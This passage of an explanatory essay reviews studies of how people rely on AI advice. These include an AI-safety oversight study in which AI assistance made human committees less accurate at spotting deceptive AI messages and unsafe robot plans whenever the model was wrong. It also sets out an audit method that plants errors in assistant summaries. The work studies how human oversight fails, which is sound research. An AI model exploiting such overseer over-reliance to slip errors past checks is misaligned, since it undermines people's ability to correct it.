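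Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. They chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, and didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was. Some participants also saw which words in each review had influenced the AI's advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 29.6% | 38.9% |
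| Resistance rate | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sum | 101.5% | 108.4% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people who saw only the advice also kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answers. The highlighted words raised the adoption rate, with borderline statistical significance, and did not clearly lower the resistance rate. Neither trust ratings nor final accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so a team that looked only at those would have missed the change in adoption.

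Other explanations have made people follow the AI more often without helping them catch its errors. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted features, but resisted wrong advice less often than when they had no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 points overall. This gain can't have come from catching more errors, because people overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

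Recording people's answers before they see the assistant's advice changes how they rely on it. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions don't start with one. Answering first also helps protect people from wrong advice, so they may resist it better in such a test than at work. One way to avoid these problems is to compare people who have the assistant with similar people who don't.

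### Less accurate where the model is wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks resembled overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

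The committees working without assistance were right on 62.5% of the items, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 65.3%. Out of every 100 items, both were right on about 50, only the model on 15 or 16, only the committees on 13, and neither on 22. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into parts, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

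| Committee accuracy | Possible answers from Sonnet | Task divided by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items, unassisted | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, assisted | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong, unassisted | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items the model got wrong, assisted | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the committees became much less accurate on the items Sonnet got wrong. The unassisted committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on about 13 of every 100 items in the full set, and that number fell to about seven when the committees had Sonnet's suggestions.

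The change also affected serious errors. On detailed plans that would have been unsafe for the robot to carry out, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's. Accuracy on safe plans rose, but rejecting a safe plan usually does less harm than carrying out an unsafe one.

Offering alternatives didn't help people much when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. In the deception task, when one of the other suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Dividing the task sometimes left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

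Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that assistance caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that participants were randomly assigned to them. Some groups were small, with only 11 people judging the robot tasks unassisted, for example. On two sets of questions, the models in the comparison could search the web but the versions that assisted people couldn't, so some of the help may have been worse than the model's own answers.

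A difference in ability between the groups wouldn't easily explain the whole pattern, though. Less able people should do worse whether the model was right or wrong. The assisted committees did worse where it was wrong but better where it was right, which is what we would expect if they were following the model. The effect of assistance also varied widely by task. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

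Shi and colleagues then had a computer choose between the human's answer and the model's, using measures such as confidence. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the human's answers or always using the model's, whichever were better.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gave the fullest early answer, combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems in those experiments were older than today's assistants. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be combined. A difference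 of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people on average, but people with AI did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the earlier analysis found no clear loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

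The 2026 result warrants some caution. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how any one team will perform.

The 2024 analysis gives a better idea of when a person adds something. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both outcomes with an equally accurate AI:

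| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. On the hotel reviews, people could have scored 73% by accepting every answer, so their changes must have introduced more errors than they fixed. In Shi's data, people instead made too few useful corrections. Someone who can't tell which answers to doubt is likely to make both mistakes.

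Combining human and AI judgments can improve accuracy when people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone, because their errors cancelled out. Assistance that leads people to repeat the model's mistakes reduces this benefit. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, although other differences between those experiments might explain this.

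### An audit for a team

An average from hundreds of experiments can't tell a company whether its own staff catch errors in contract summaries. Suppose 20 employees do this work. The company could test them as follows:

1. Collect contracts and work out the right answers. Two people should agree on each answer after reading the contract itself.
2. Plant errors in copies of the assistant's summaries. Some should be wrong figures and some missing clauses, and they should resemble mistakes the assistant has really made. Label each error by what it would cost if nobody caught it.
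3. For half of the summaries, chosen at random, have employees write down the key terms from the contract before they see the summary. For the other half, let them work as usual.
4. Count the errors they catch at each level of cost, the correct statements they wrongly change, and the time they take.
5. Destroy the altered copies and show employees what they missed.
6. Repeat the audit with new contracts whenever the model changes.

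The test's answer key needs checking because a mistake in it can make good judgment look like over-reliance. Shi and colleagues describe an item on which people seemed to have wrongly accepted a model's verdict that an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. When the researchers read the agent's record, they found the behaviour the model had described.

The half where employees answer first gives the adoption and resistance rates. The other half gives the catch rate in ordinary work, which is d in the checking rule. If employees catch far more errors when they answer first, the company can also use this method to improve its checks.

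The company should treat both halves alike in every other way. In Shi's project, some questions at first had about seven unassisted answers each but only three assisted ones. Larger committees vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was. On another set of questions, the software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none from one assisted group. That made assistance look better than it was. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems before reporting their results.

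#### Catch rates by cost

A single catch rate can be misleading when some errors are more serious than others. Suppose employees catch 90 of 100 minor errors but only 60 of 100 serious ones, which is 75% overall. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error and each missed one wastes 240 minutes, missed serious errors waste an average of 1.9 minutes per summary. Using the overall catch rate would give only 1.2 minutes. If minor errors are equally common and each missed one wastes ten minutes, they waste about one second per summary, so any extra checking time should go to serious errors.

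#### How many errors to plant

The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for a catch rate, in percentage points.

| Planted errors | If people catch 80% | If people catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 | ±22 |
| 50 | ±11 | ±14 |
| 100 | ±8 | ±10 |
| 400 | ±4 | ±5 |

About 100 errors at each level of cost are enough for a usable estimate.

These margins assume that each result is independent, but a careless employee will miss several errors. If each person faces m errors, the number of errors that effectively count is

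planted errors / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person catches everything or nothing. If ρ is 0.1, 100 errors spread over ten people count as 53, and the same errors spread over 20 people count as 71. It is therefore better to give a few errors each to many employees than many errors to a few.

Planting errors also reduces the number of tasks a study needs. In the example of the two users, only 15 of 100 tasks tested whether they could resist wrong advice, and the difference between 6 and 11 out of 15 could be due to chance. Without planted errors, a team would need about 670 tasks to get 100 that test this.

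The test shouldn't include too many planted errors, though, or employees will learn to expect them. If the assistant normally gets 5% of clauses wrong, a summary of 20 clauses should contain about one error on average. Some summaries should contain none and others two or three, so that employees don't stop looking after finding one. At that rate, planting 100 serious and 100 minor errors takes 200 summaries, or ten per employee.

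#### When people know about the planted errors

Employees who know that a batch contains planted errors will probably search harder than usual, so their catch rate may overstate how many errors they find in ordinary work. They may also reject more correct statements, so the audit has to count those rejections too. None of the experiments described here compared people who knew about planted errors with people who didn't, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

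A company can test whether employees miss an assistant's errors because they aren't looking for them. It should tell all employees that audits take place during the year, then give them a batch of the assistant's work with known errors and warn a random half that the batch contains errors. If the warned employees catch 90% of the errors and the others catch 50%, the staff know how to find the errors but don't usually look. If both groups catch 50%, more vigilance won't help, and the company needs a different check, such as comparing every notice period the assistant reports with the contract.

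The audit can also change people's behaviour. The programmers in Dissanayake's study fixed more hidden defects after seeing the results of their earlier work. A second audit the following week may therefore overstate how well people normally work, and one a few months later will be a better guide.

#### After the model changes

A small audit can detect only a large change. If employees caught 80% of serious errors before an update, the company needs about 40 planted errors in each audit for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. It needs about 140 to detect a fall to 65%.

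The new audit should include both the old kinds of error and the kinds the new model makes. If employees catch fewer of the old kinds, they have probably become less careful. If they still catch those but miss the new ones, they are checking for the old model's weaknesses. In the earlier example, where an update moved errors from scans to clean files, the owner would have scored perfectly on an audit that planted errors only in scans, even though all four of the new model's errors in clean files went unnoticed.
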